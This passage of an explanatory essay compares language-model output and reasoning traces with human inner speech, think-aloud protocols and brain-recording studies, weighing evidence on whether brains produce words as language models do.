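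Brinthaupt and his co-authors also object to the second questionnaire, the one Heavey and colleagues gave their students. It asks what portion of a person's experience consists of each of five things (inner speech, mental images, emotions, sensations, and thoughts without words or images). The answers can sum to more than 100 percent, because someone can talk silently and picture something at the same moment. But the students' average answers sum to more than 280 percent, so they would have to be having nearly three of the five at once, all day. It seems more likely that they weren't estimating proportions.

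The critics also doubt DES because its samples are small and its results depend on participants' memories and interviewers' interpretations. People also leave out what they think is irrelevant. In one experiment, viewers of car accident videos seldom mentioned that the road was dry, but nearly all correctly said so when asked. A DES participant might fail to mention inner speech in the same way. Notes made at the beep reduce the memory problem, but they can't help with something the participant never thought to write down. Brinthaupt and colleagues add that random beeps miss many of the situations that make people talk to themselves. That would be a flaw in a study of why people do it, but random beeps are supposed to catch uneventful moments in proportion to how common they are. Brinthaupt and colleagues accept that such data would measure overall frequency if the method's other problems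 were solved.

### Thought without words

If DES is roughly right, people have other kinds of experience in the moments without inner speech. Hurlburt's participants report mental images, emotions, and sensations such as the colour of a flashing light, each in about a quarter of samples or more. They also report what he calls unsymbolized thinking, which means having a specific thought without words, images or other symbols.

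Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, give the example of Abigail, who is wondering specifically whether her friend Julio will pick her up in his car or his truck. She isn't saying "Julio" or "truck" to herself, and she isn't picturing either vehicle. Another participant, Evelyn, was watching an advertisement for an internet provider and wondering whether it was cheaper than her own. When asked about that moment, she worded the thought differently almost every time, though its meaning stayed the same. People who report inner speech usually give the same words each time, so Hurlburt and Akhter think Evelyn was finding words for a thought that had none. They say that unsymbolized thoughts usually arrive all at once, and that one participant had two at the same time, about dragging her feet and about her laundry. A sentence can't arrive all at once, and neither can a model's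 output, which comes one token at a time.

Many people, including some consciousness researchers, think unsymbolized thinking is impossible. Evelyn could have had words in mind and forgotten them, remembering only the gist. Hurlburt and Akhter describe only what Abigail experienced, so they do not rule out words somewhere in her brain. Other theorists accept the reports but treat unsymbolized thinking as the extreme case of condensed inner speech, in which only the meaning remains. Hurlburt finds that inner speech mostly comes in complete sentences, whereas Fernyhough thinks it is usually condensed. Part of this dispute over frequency may arise because they put the same wordless moments into different categories.

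On any of these readings, those moments contain no sentences. The true share of moments with inner speech may well be higher than DES finds, but it would have to be more than double for most moments to contain any, and some of that speech would be only a word or two. The early beeper study suggests inner speech is more common, but its students filled in a questionnaire and had no practice in telling inner speech from other kinds of thinking. Many people probably do not think in sentences most of the time.

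Model output can resemble only the part of a person's thinking that is already in words. People may overestimate how large that part is, because those who listen for an inner voice are quite likely to start talking to themselves.

### People who report little inner speech

Nostalgebraist suspected that not everyone's mind worked like his, and some experimental evidence supports this. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) started with 1,037 people who had answered a questionnaire about their inner experience, with items such as whether they think through problems by talking to themselves. They recruited 47 of them with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores. The participants memorised short lists of words and judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. They also alternated between adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next, in one round without an on-screen cue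 showing which to do.

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in order, out of 5 (dissimilar words) | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words recalled in order, out of 5 (similar-sounding words) | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes spelled alike, such as "bone" and "cone" | 92% correct | 84% correct |
| Rhymes spelled differently, such as "drawer" and "door" | 84% correct | 78% correct |
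| Alternating sums with no cue | 95% correct | 93% correct |

The differences in memory and rhyming were modest but statistically reliable. The difference in the sums was not statistically reliable, and the groups did equally well at telling apart silhouettes of cats and dogs. In the memory and rhyming tasks, people with little inner speech who said they had talked aloud did about as well as people with more inner speech. Perhaps saying the words helps, whether silently or aloud, but the participants chose whether to talk, and only 13 of the 46 did so in the memory task. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants had instead tapped one finger for one kind of task and another finger for the other.

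Nedergaard and Lupyan propose the name anendophasia for having no inner speech at all. Their experiments can't show that anyone has it, because they selected the low-inner-speech group by questionnaire score, and a low score doesn't mean a person has no inner speech. Lind (2025) raises a similar objection in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepting the differences between the groups but calling the conclusion that some people entirely lack inner speech unfounded. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* points out that both sides cite Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES). But DES would also struggle to settle the question, because six beeps a day for five days sample only 30 moments. A person who uses inner speech in one moment out of twenty has about a one in five chance of reporting none in all 30.

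## Does model text read like human thought when the two are compared directly?

Based on one sample, Wei called GPT-3's stream of thought indistinguishable from a person's. Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, using more than 2,000 essays from a collection by the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King. In these essays, undergraduates had typed whatever passed through their minds, without editing it. The researchers gave a model the first half of each essay and told it to write 24 more sentences in the same style and tone. They then compared the result with what the student had written next.

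They used two small models. Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, had some training in following instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a reasoning model of the same size, made by training a Llama model on worked examples of reasoning. Each model continued the essays once from the text alone and once from the text plus a list of the writer's personality traits.

The main measure was cosine similarity. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the measure is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The two halves of a student's essay scored 0.497 on average, which is the score a program would get by copying the first half as its continuation. The models' continuations scored reliably lower against the real second halves, and the effect sizes in the paper imply averages of about 0.4.

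A continuation could be human and still score low. One essay is by a student in a dorm room who is about to meet the other members of a fraternity. The student might go on to write about homesickness, a haircut or an overdue assignment, and a second student asked to finish the essay would probably choose something else. The study has no second human continuation as a baseline. If other students' attempts also averaged 0.4, the models would be doing as well as people. The scores do show that the models kept to the writer's preoccupations less closely than the writer did.

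The other measures gave mixed results. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a perplexity of 2 means each token was, on average, as hard to guess as a coin toss. The students' essays scored 2.73, Llama's continuations about 1.9 and DeepSeek's about 3.9, so only Llama's text was more predictable than the students'. On a standard reading-ease scale, Llama's continuations from the text alone (83.8) almost matched the real second halves (83.5), while the students' first halves were harder to read (75.5). A personality classifier scored all the model text lower on "openness", which the researchers connect with less spontaneous, less linear thinking. But DeepSeek's extraversion score on the same classifier fell from 0.96 to 0.32 between a first draft and a version written after the model's "thinking", and the researchers advise caution about such shifts.

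The printed examples are more informative than the scores. The student in the dorm room is trying to type quietly because a roommate wants a nap, and misses a friend called Pamela most and another called Michael second most. DeepSeek's continuation starts many sentences with "I have to" and covers the gym, sleep, vitamins and mental health. Llama's keeps returning to being quiet for the roommate. When the prompt includes personality traits, Llama starts with a white shirt and a black sweater and ends up hoping to "leave a lasting legacy". Another student complains of sore eyes from staring at the keys. A model can write that sentence too, but it isn't in pain when it does. Larger models might avoid the repetition, and neither of these was a pure base model like the one Constantin wrote about.

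### A model playing a child

Children's private speech is easier than inner speech to compare with model text because researchers can record it. Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, told GPT-4o, an assistant that writes no reasoning trace, that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with blocks on the floor. They ran eight sessions of 20 replies each, feeding the model only its own earlier replies. After they removed descriptions of actions, such as walking over to the blocks, 509 utterances remained.

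They sorted these with a ten-category scheme that Winsler and colleagues had developed for children in 2003. The categories are exclamations ("oops"), nonwords such as humming, descriptions of the task or surroundings, descriptions of oneself, evaluation or encouragement, plans, commands to oneself, questions and answers, transitions ("okay, next"), and everything else. Two researchers classified every utterance independently and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

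The result depended heavily on which children Liang and colleagues compared the model with. In the 2003 study, 32 children built a copy of a given structure with an adult's help, and the correlation between their category shares and GPT-4o's was 0.01. In a 2021 study by Uçar and Sofu, 18 Turkish children played freely, and the correlation was 0.93. The correlation between the two groups of children was only 0.13. Liang and colleagues conclude that the task affects the content of private speech more than whether the speaker is a child or a model. Free play lets speakers choose their own topics, as the prompt let GPT-4o do, while a set goal leads them to give more instructions. That is plausible, but the two groups also differed in country and language, and two groups are too few to separate these influences.

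The 0.93 correlation is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because with only ten categories, one large shared category can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Descriptions of the task or surroundings made up 48.8 percent of GPT-4o's utterances and were unusually common among the Turkish children too. In an invented example where that category takes 49 percent in both sets and the other nine shares are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the correlation is still 0.92.

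Liang and colleagues think GPT-4o describes its surroundings so much because it learned from text written for absent readers, who need to be told what is in the room, whereas a child can see the blocks. GPT-4o also never produced an utterance in the "everything else" category, which includes off-topic remarks. That category made up 20.6 percent of the children's utterances in the 2003 study and 4.2 percent in the later one. The researchers attribute the difference to the training that keeps assistants relevant to their prompts. They also accept that the model may have been echoing children's stories, since the prompt asked it to play a child.

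To get around this, they gave an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, lists to recall without mentioning self-talk. The model added remarks such as "as best you can" when the list had 100 items or more, but not when it had seven. Children also talk to themselves more when a task is hard. But a few phrases in an exploratory test are weak evidence that the model does something similar, because a model that loses track of a long list may just fall back on common wording.

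### Thinking aloud

Researchers usually study adults' reasoning as it unfolds with the think-aloud method, reconstructing a person's steps from a transcript. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used it to study chess and other problems, and the results helped them design early AI programs. Classic studies often had only a handful of participants because coding the transcripts takes so long. Wurgaft and colleagues, in their study of the Game of 24, used a language model to convert each transcript into a graph of the calculations the person had tried. Coding 50 transcripts by hand had taken more than eight hours.

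Thinking aloud might change the thinking it is meant to reveal. To check, Wurgaft and colleagues had another 60 people play without asking them to talk. This group solved 53 percent of the problems and took about 118 seconds, compared with 49 percent and 125 seconds for people thinking aloud. So talking slows people down a little, but the same problems were hard for both groups. An earlier analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes what people do.

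Even so, the recording doesn't capture thought exactly. Software reminded quiet participants to keep talking, yet the researchers still dropped 1,240 of 6,400 trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. Most of those participants were presumably thinking about something. People also leave out steps they have practised until they no longer notice them. Someone who says "eight times three is 24" doesn't report how the answer came to them. When a thought is wordless, the recording may contain words that were never in the person's head.

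People do little explicit planning in what they say. In the 4,947 usable trials, they set a subgoal, such as getting to 12 first, only 9 percent of the time, and 58 percent of participants never set one. Participants tried more sums in the trials they failed than in those they solved.

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used such recordings to test how well a model imitates a student. The recordings contained 630 remarks from ten students working on chemistry problems with tutoring software. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a student's latest remark and asked it for the next thing a novice would say. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and went on to solve the whole problem.

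The model's remarks had an average similarity of only 0.16 to what the students said next, but this measure has the same weakness as the essay scores. The researchers also measured how closely each remark followed from what came before it, which doesn't require the model to guess a particular sentence. GPT-4.1's remarks followed the preceding text much more closely than the students' did, by 0.22 on the similarity scale, and by 0.44 when the prompt also included the problem and the tutor's feedback. This consistent difference counts against the text claim, at least for an assistant with a short prompt. Borchers and his co-authors suggest that the model learned from experts' polished solutions, and that it doesn't have the limited working memory and frustration that break up a student's talk.

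### Traces and people on the same problems

Reasoning traces resemble thinking aloud more closely than final answers do, and they contain more evaluation. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), 18.8 percent of the steps in traces involved evaluation, compared with 5.4 percent in final answers. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compares five reasoning models with five ordinary ones. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences and used a larger share of those sentences to abandon an approach or express uncertainty.

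The largest direct comparison with people comes from Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems, and 450 traces from 15 models working on the same problems. The problems included story problems with a definite solution and open-ended cases. GPT-4.1 rated each recording or trace for 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

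| Element | People, right answer | Models, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going back to an earlier step | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Setting and adjusting goals | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Checking a particular step | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Averaged over all answers, the models scored higher on each of these, and on 25 of the 28 elements in all. But they were also right more often, about 80 percent of the time judging from the averages, compared with less than 40 percent for people. When both were wrong, people backtracked, checked and judged their progress more than models did.

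Length may account for some of the models' lead. In one printed example, the person used 285 words and the model 744. The adjustment for length divides by its logarithm, which is only about 17 percent larger for the model's text, although a text more than twice as long has many more chances to include a given element. "Right" is also a loose term for the open-ended problems, where GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one written by another model. This may have favoured answers that sounded like a model's.

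People scored higher overall than model text on awareness of their circumstances and on self-awareness, which means assessing one's own knowledge and ability. Their lead in self-awareness was small (0.86 to 0.80) and came from people who got the problem wrong, some of whom said things like "I am not good at this type of problems." Among right answers, model text scored higher on self-awareness.

In the printed example, the solver has to imagine being hurt by a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. The human participant answers as the person who is hurt, writing that "the reason it hurts is because timely texting is important to me". The smaller version of Olmo 3 Think answers as an outside adviser. It begins "Okay, so I need to figure out what's going on with this friend" and then refers to the situation "the user described". Both conclude that the friends have different communication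 styles.

Li and colleagues also found that people's reasoning sounded much less coherent when it went wrong. People's coherence score was 1.81 for right answers and 1.02 for wrong ones. The models' failing traces read almost as well as their successful ones, with a difference of only 0.18, possibly because models produce locally consistent text by default.

"Wait" and "hmm" are probably the words that make a trace sound most like someone muttering over a problem, but they are a poor guide to how much the model is reconsidering. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts a list of such phrases but treats the total as a surface measure because its researchers hadn't yet checked the list against hand-labelled examples. The list includes "actually" and "rather than", which people often write without changing their minds. Some of the apparent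 hesitation is also a habit of style that the opening word can trigger. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that starting a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently leads to a long, self-checking style, while an opening such as "To" leads to a more direct one.

More revision does not mean better reasoning either. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyses 6,000 traces by the model Qwen3-8B on 60 competition maths problems, and finds more revision in the incorrect traces, often in bursts near the end. Li and colleagues found the reverse for models. Difficulty may explain the conflict. A model stuck on a competition problem may keep trying, as people did in the Game of 24, but on an everyday problem it may not detect its mistake.

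None of these studies asked readers to guess which texts were human, so Wei's claim that nobody could tell them apart is still untested. Of the model texts, traces come closest to human thought on the features measured, but they resemble what people say when thinking aloud on a set task. In the table below, the entries for inner speech are based mainly on people's descriptions of it, and the entries for base models are based mostly on how the models work.

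| Feature | Base-model text | Assistant answer | Reasoning trace | Inner speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences or fragments | Follows the prompt's style, usually full sentences | Full sentences in orderly paragraphs | Mostly full sentences, with muttered openings | Anything from one word to full sentences |
| Addressee | Whoever the imitated text addresses | The user | Nobody directly, though it may mention "the user" | Oneself, or an imagined listener |
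| Topic drift | Free to drift, or to get stuck in a loop | Very little | Little, since it stays on the problem | Common when the mind wanders |
| Self-interruption | Only if the imitated text has it | Rare | Frequent ("wait", "hmm") | Some people describe it, but few data |
| Revision | Rare, and only by adding text | Little visible | Frequent, but earlier attempts stay in the text | Can drop a thought entirely |
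| Tie to goals and body | Describes those of an imagined writer | The user's request | Solving the set problem | The person's own plans, worries and sensations |

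## Does the brain produce words the way a language model does?

Neuroscientists can test the mechanism claim without relying on how model text reads. They record people's brain activity during a story, run the same story through a language model, and check how well the model's activations predict the recordings. The predictions are often good, and some researchers conclude that brains and models share basic principles. But most of these experiments study people listening or reading, while the mechanism claim is about how people produce their own words.

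### Predicting brain activity from activations

The usual tool is called an encoding model. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) defines it by two parts: something that turns each piece of language into a list of numbers, and a linear formula that turns those numbers into a predicted brain response. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, used 43 language models for the first part. In one of their three sets of recordings, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers gave the models the same sentences and fitted a formula for each voxel:

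predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The a's are the model's activations for a sentence. The w's are weights, which the researchers choose to make the predictions match the measured responses as closely as possible. With enough weights, almost any list of numbers can match the data it was fitted to, so the researchers hold back some sentences and test the formula on those. They also allow for noise in the brain recordings, which vary even when the same person reads the same sentence twice. This variation limits how well anything could predict them.

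brain score = correlation on held-back sentences ÷ ceiling

If the ceiling is 0.32 and the predictions correlate with the real responses at 0.24, the score is 0.75.

The best model, a large version of GPT-2, scored close to 100 percent of the ceiling on two of the three sets. But the ceiling for the passages was a correlation of only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the responses. On recordings of people listening to five-minute stories, the same model reached 32 percent of a ceiling of 0.20.

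Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). Skill at other tasks, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical, showed no such relationship. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. But they also tested untrained models with random weights. The untrained GPT-2 still averaged about 51 percent, only about 20 percent below its trained version, so a good part of the fit can't come from learning to predict words.

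*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) offers another explanation. A model that predicts text well has to pick up grammar, word meanings and the topic under discussion. A person needs the same information to understand a story, so the model's activations will help to predict the person's brain activity even if the two systems use the information differently. Antonello and Huth compared 97 sets of features, taken from many kinds of language software, with brain recordings of five people listening to podcasts. Features that were good for predicting the next word fit the recordings better, but so did features that were useful for translating English into German, a task the listeners presumably weren't doing.

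They also found that, within a single model, the middle layers matched the brain better than the late layers almost everywhere in the cortex. The late layers are the best at predicting the next word, so they should have matched the brain best if prediction explained the fit.

Newer work has made the fit look more reliable, but also less informative about mechanism. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Model activations predicted brain activity in all three languages. However, the choice of layer made little difference, and features that take context into account did not consistently beat a fixed list of numbers for each word. The scans averaged activity over large regions and took one image every two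 seconds, which may have hidden some of the effect of context. Studies with electrodes do find an advantage for features that include context.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, is even more sceptical. Jia required models to beat controls such as random features and features shifted in time, and none of 146 candidate results passed every test. But only 35 of 414 comparisons showed a positive correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity to begin with. The study barely reproduced the usual fit, so it is weak evidence about what causes that fit.

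### Does the brain guess the next word?

People can guess upcoming words. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, had 50 people go through a podcast transcript, guessing each word from the ten before it. They were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for always guessing "the". Roughly the same words were easy to predict for people and for GPT-2, and for about half of the words, people's most common guess was also GPT-2's top prediction.

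To test whether people predict the next word without being asked, Goldstein and colleagues played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains. Using numbers that represent each word, they could predict brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the patients heard the word. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, brain activity matched that guess before the patients heard the word, and afterwards it matched the word the speaker said. This suggests that the patients' brains were predicting a specific word before they heard the real one.

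A formula fitted to predict brain activity from the next word may succeed only because neighbouring words are related. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Sherlock Holmes". Someone who knows that the next word is "Holmes" can probably guess that the listener is now hearing "Sherlock". The formula can use the same link, so it may be predicting the brain's response to "Sherlock" even if the brain has no expectation of "Holmes".

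Schönmann and colleagues reproduced the main effects with a different kind of brain recording. They then replaced the brain data with the sound of the story, which can't predict anything. They could still use the upcoming word to estimate the sound that came before it, and in most of the data the estimates were better when the word was easy to guess, which is the other supposed sign of prediction. Removing repeated word pairs, a precaution Goldstein and colleagues had taken, didn't get rid of the effect. The evidence from GPT-2's wrong guesses may have the same problem, because GPT-2 derived those guesses from the words the patients had just heard.

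Listeners may still predict upcoming words. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the study, says only that such correlations can't establish a mechanism and asks for experiments that intervene. Older evidence for prediction is that brain activity rises about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word and that people read such words more slowly, although both effects could reflect the effort of fitting the word into the sentence. If the brain does predict, it probably predicts more than the next word. Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, found signs of surprise at several time scales, from short stretches of a story to longer ones.

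Recordings of people talking are more relevant to inner speech than recordings of people listening, because a speaker usually has some idea of what comes next, while a listener has to guess. *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* covers about 50 hours of speech by four patients chatting with family and hospital staff. Activations from Whisper, a model that transcribes speech, predicted the patients' brain activity both while they talked and while they listened. In another study of conversation, *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, language model activations best matched the speaker's brain activity about 300 milliseconds before each word. We would expect this timing if the brain worked like a language model, but also under any other theory in which speakers choose a word before they say it.

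### Prediction as an objective and as a process

In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander thinks that arguments about whether people or models are "next-token predictors" usually confuse several levels. He writes that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and it produces brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting what their senses will report next and adjusting themselves when they are wrong. A person with such a brain can do arithmetic, but when they carry the one, they aren't thinking about reproduction or guessing the teacher's next word, even though both help explain why they can add.

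Alexander describes models in the same way. AI companies take the place of evolution, next-token prediction is the learning method, and whatever the model computes is the result. His example is how Claude breaks lines in fixed-width text. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and rotates such shapes to compare positions. A line break is itself a token, so Claude is literally predicting the next token, but no one would have learned about the helices from knowing that.

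This is a good answer to people who say that a model can't be reasoning because it only predicts words. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the brain and the model produce words by the same mechanism. If a training objective leaves open what the trained system computes, two systems that learned by prediction may work quite differently. Alexander allows for such differences and says that some could matter. He also assumes that predictive coding is the brain's main way of learning, which is a popular theory but not an established one.

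In *That Thing in Your Head Called Language*, Elan Barenholtz (2025) makes a much stronger claim, that human language is itself a system of this kind. He asks readers to think for a minute and then consider who did the thinking. His answer is that "Language runs in us—on us—but it's not us." On this view, the voice in a person's head is a language generator alongside an older, animal intelligence that perceives and feels.

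Barenholtz's main argument is that models learn to talk from text alone. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, he calls language "autogenerative", meaning that it contains the structure needed to continue itself. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for language to contain this structure if people didn't use it to produce language.

But a method can produce humanlike text without being the one people use, just as a chess program can find a grandmaster's move without thinking as the grandmaster does. The resemblance can also be explained by the training text. The people who wrote it had things to say and knew how the world works, so their sentences follow one another in regular ways. A model can learn those regularities whatever process produced them.

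### Language and reasoning in the brain

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue that people can lose their language and still reason, which would mean that the voice in the head doesn't do all of a person's thinking. Their evidence comes partly from people with global aphasia, who can barely speak or understand sentences after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, work out what caused an event, and play chess. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia who had trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence. The men could still solve subtraction problems, where the order of the numbers also matters.

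Brain scans of healthy people support this. A network of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes responds strongly when people read or hear language, but little or not at all when they do sums, solve logic puzzles or read computer code. Samuel Hammond argued that deliberate thinking is internalised language, citing a scan that showed activity in a language area during syllogisms. But that part of the frontal lobe also contains tissue that responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, so the activity may not have been linguistic.

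The patients' reasoning shows that an adult can solve some hard problems without a working language system, which fits the reports of unsymbolized thinking. It does not prove that healthy people never reason in words. The patients also learned to speak long before they lost their language, and language may have helped them acquire the skills they kept.

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues apply the same division to models in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to write "the keys to the cabinet are" rather than "is". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Someone who tells a friend that the sofa won't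 fit through the door needs formal competence to put the sentence together and functional competence to judge whether the sofa will fit.

When Mahowald and colleagues wrote, models had nearly mastered formal linguistic competence, but their functional competence was unreliable. Reasoning models have since become much better at functional tasks. The distinction still matters for the brain studies because Schrimpf and colleagues found that models predicted activity better in the language network than elsewhere in the brain. The best evidence of a likeness therefore comes from the areas that handle sentences, which contribute little to deciding about the sofa.

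Barenholtz can accept nearly all of this. He already separates language from the animal intelligence beside it, so we might expect to see aphasia if language broke down and that intelligence survived. The evidence counts more heavily against the view that all of a person's reasoning is a stream of predicted words.

### Starting with something to say

Barenholtz's account has more difficulty explaining how people speak. *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production* lists the steps of producing a word in the theory of Willem Levelt and his colleagues. Someone who wants to warn a neighbour about a loose dog starts with the concept. They select the word "dog" rather than "animal" or "poodle", retrieve its sounds, arrange them into syllables, and then prepare and make the mouth movements. *Prediction and Production of Simple Mathematical Equations* adds that speakers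 check both what they plan to say and what they say.

Speakers plan only part of what they say in advance. *Inter-subject variability modulates phonological advance planning in the production of adjective-noun phrases* explains that encoding one word at a time would make speech halting, while preparing whole sentences would overload memory and cause long pauses. How far ahead people plan seems to vary with the speaker, the situation and what they are planning. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, researchers recorded from a brain area that prepares movement while two people with speech implants tried to talk. The activity represented the sounds of a whole upcoming word, but mostly only the first word of a longer utterance, so the plan for moving the mouth is short even if the speaker knows roughly where the sentence is going.

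The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes frontal areas that are active while people prepare an answer to a question and differ from the areas most active while they say it. Electrically stimulating these frontal areas can disrupt the planning, which is some causal evidence that they are involved in it.

Barenholtz writes, "We begin sentences without knowing how they will end." This is often true of the wording, but people who don't know their last word may still know what they want to express, such as a complaint about the train.

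Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, come close to testing whether a speaker's message shapes the next word more than the previous words do, which would count against the mechanism claim. They start from the sentence "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail." After "It's not against the law to", many verbs are possible, including "drink" and "gamble". The rest of the sentence makes "send" much more likely. They measure how much the later words add to the earlier ones:

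contribution of later words = log [ p(word | words before and after) ÷ p(word | words before) ]

Suppose "send" has a probability of 0.001 given only the beginning of the sentence and 0.2 given all of it. The ratio is 200, and its natural logarithm is about 5.3. If the beginning had already made "send" likely, as in "I went to the post office to", the later words would add much less.

Text from a language model would also have high values, because the model picks later words to suit the earlier ones, so a high value doesn't prove that the speaker planned ahead. Slips of the tongue are better evidence of whether speakers plan ahead. Upadhye and Futrell tried to predict which word people had said by mistake. A word was more likely to be the slip if it fitted what the speaker had already said, and less likely if it fitted what came next. The contribution of the later words was the best contextual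 predictor.

So something in people does seem to favour whatever word usually comes next, and it shows when they make mistakes. But the rest of the sentence tends to suit the word they meant. Someone who meant "send" might say "It's not against the law to keep alligators through the mail", where "through the mail" still fits "send". A language model that had sampled "keep" would probably have continued with "as pets", much as sampling "Lima" led to Peru.

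### A rhyme chosen in advance

Models aren't limited to the next word either, at least internally. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. One couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ends the second line with "rabbit". Anthropic, where the researchers work, says they had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

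They found that activations representing possible rhymes, including "rabbit", appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether these activations affected the output, they suppressed "rabbit" there, and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They could also insert another word and get a line that led up to it. The same change at other positions had no effect. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other language models.

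The researchers changed the plan and saw the line change, which is better evidence than a correlation. The software samples one token at a time, but the activations behind a token can represent a word several tokens away and steer the line towards it. This rules out one popular view of language models, that nothing beyond the next word plays any part. It also makes the model a little more like Levelt's speaker and weakens nostalgebraist's account of the babbler, which discovers what it will say only by saying it.

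A couplet is a favourable case for finding planning, since the rhyme is only a few words away and a poor word choice early in the line can make the rhyme impossible. The result doesn't show that models plan whole arguments this way. The model also derives its plan from the text so far, whereas a speaker's plan may come from an unspoken wish or memory.

Defenders of the mechanism claim could answer that the speaker's message works like a prompt. An AI assistant told to decline an invitation politely also has something to say before it writes a word. Perhaps the rest of the brain prompts the language system in much the same way, and the language system then produces the words. This is probably the most plausible version of Barenholtz's view. However, it implies that much of what decides a person's next word comes from outside the word generator, and its defenders would still have to explain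 why speakers so often carry on with their original plan after a slip.

### What each learns from

People also become fluent from far less language than models do. A child is commonly estimated to take in about 100 million words in the first ten years. The first stage of Olmo 3's base training used tens of thousands of times as much text.

The brain-score results may not depend on all that text. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024), Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on different amounts of text. A model trained on 100 million words fitted brain recordings about as well as models trained on more. Children and models may therefore learn similar information about language from similar numbers of words, and models may need the additional text for other things.

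van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, think that comparing training with childhood is a mistake, because training is closer to very fast evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution produced, whereas a model starts with random weights. This makes the difference in data less damning, but it doesn't remove it. As Alexander notes, the genome has no room for the vocabulary of a particular language, so every child has to learn that from what people say.

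Children also learn words together with what is happening around them. A child who hears "hot" may be touching a radiator, and one who says "juice" may get some. Text-only training supplies only descriptions of such events. Torres-Martínez argues in *A predictive human model of language challenges traditional views in linguistics* that models like ChatGPT therefore lack the bodily grounding they would need to model the world properly through language. Children talk to get things, to annoy a sibling, or for company, whereas prediction training rewards a base model only for matching the next token. Reinforcement learning gives models something closer to a purpose, but a developer chooses the task and the reward.

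Barenholtz has replied to objections like these that how a system acquired its settings may not matter if it ends up working in the same way. Two people can learn to swim by different methods and finish with the same stroke, so the differences in learning can't refute the mechanism claim by themselves. But they do remove one reason for believing it, because systems that learn from such different experience, for such different purposes, are less likely to arrive at the same process.

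## Is deliberate reasoning a generator of words with a checker on top?

If deliberate reasoning checks words and ideas that a generator has already produced, careful thinkers should have many bad first ideas and catch them. Psychologists have studied a similar proposal, called dual-process theory, for decades, mostly using short puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong.

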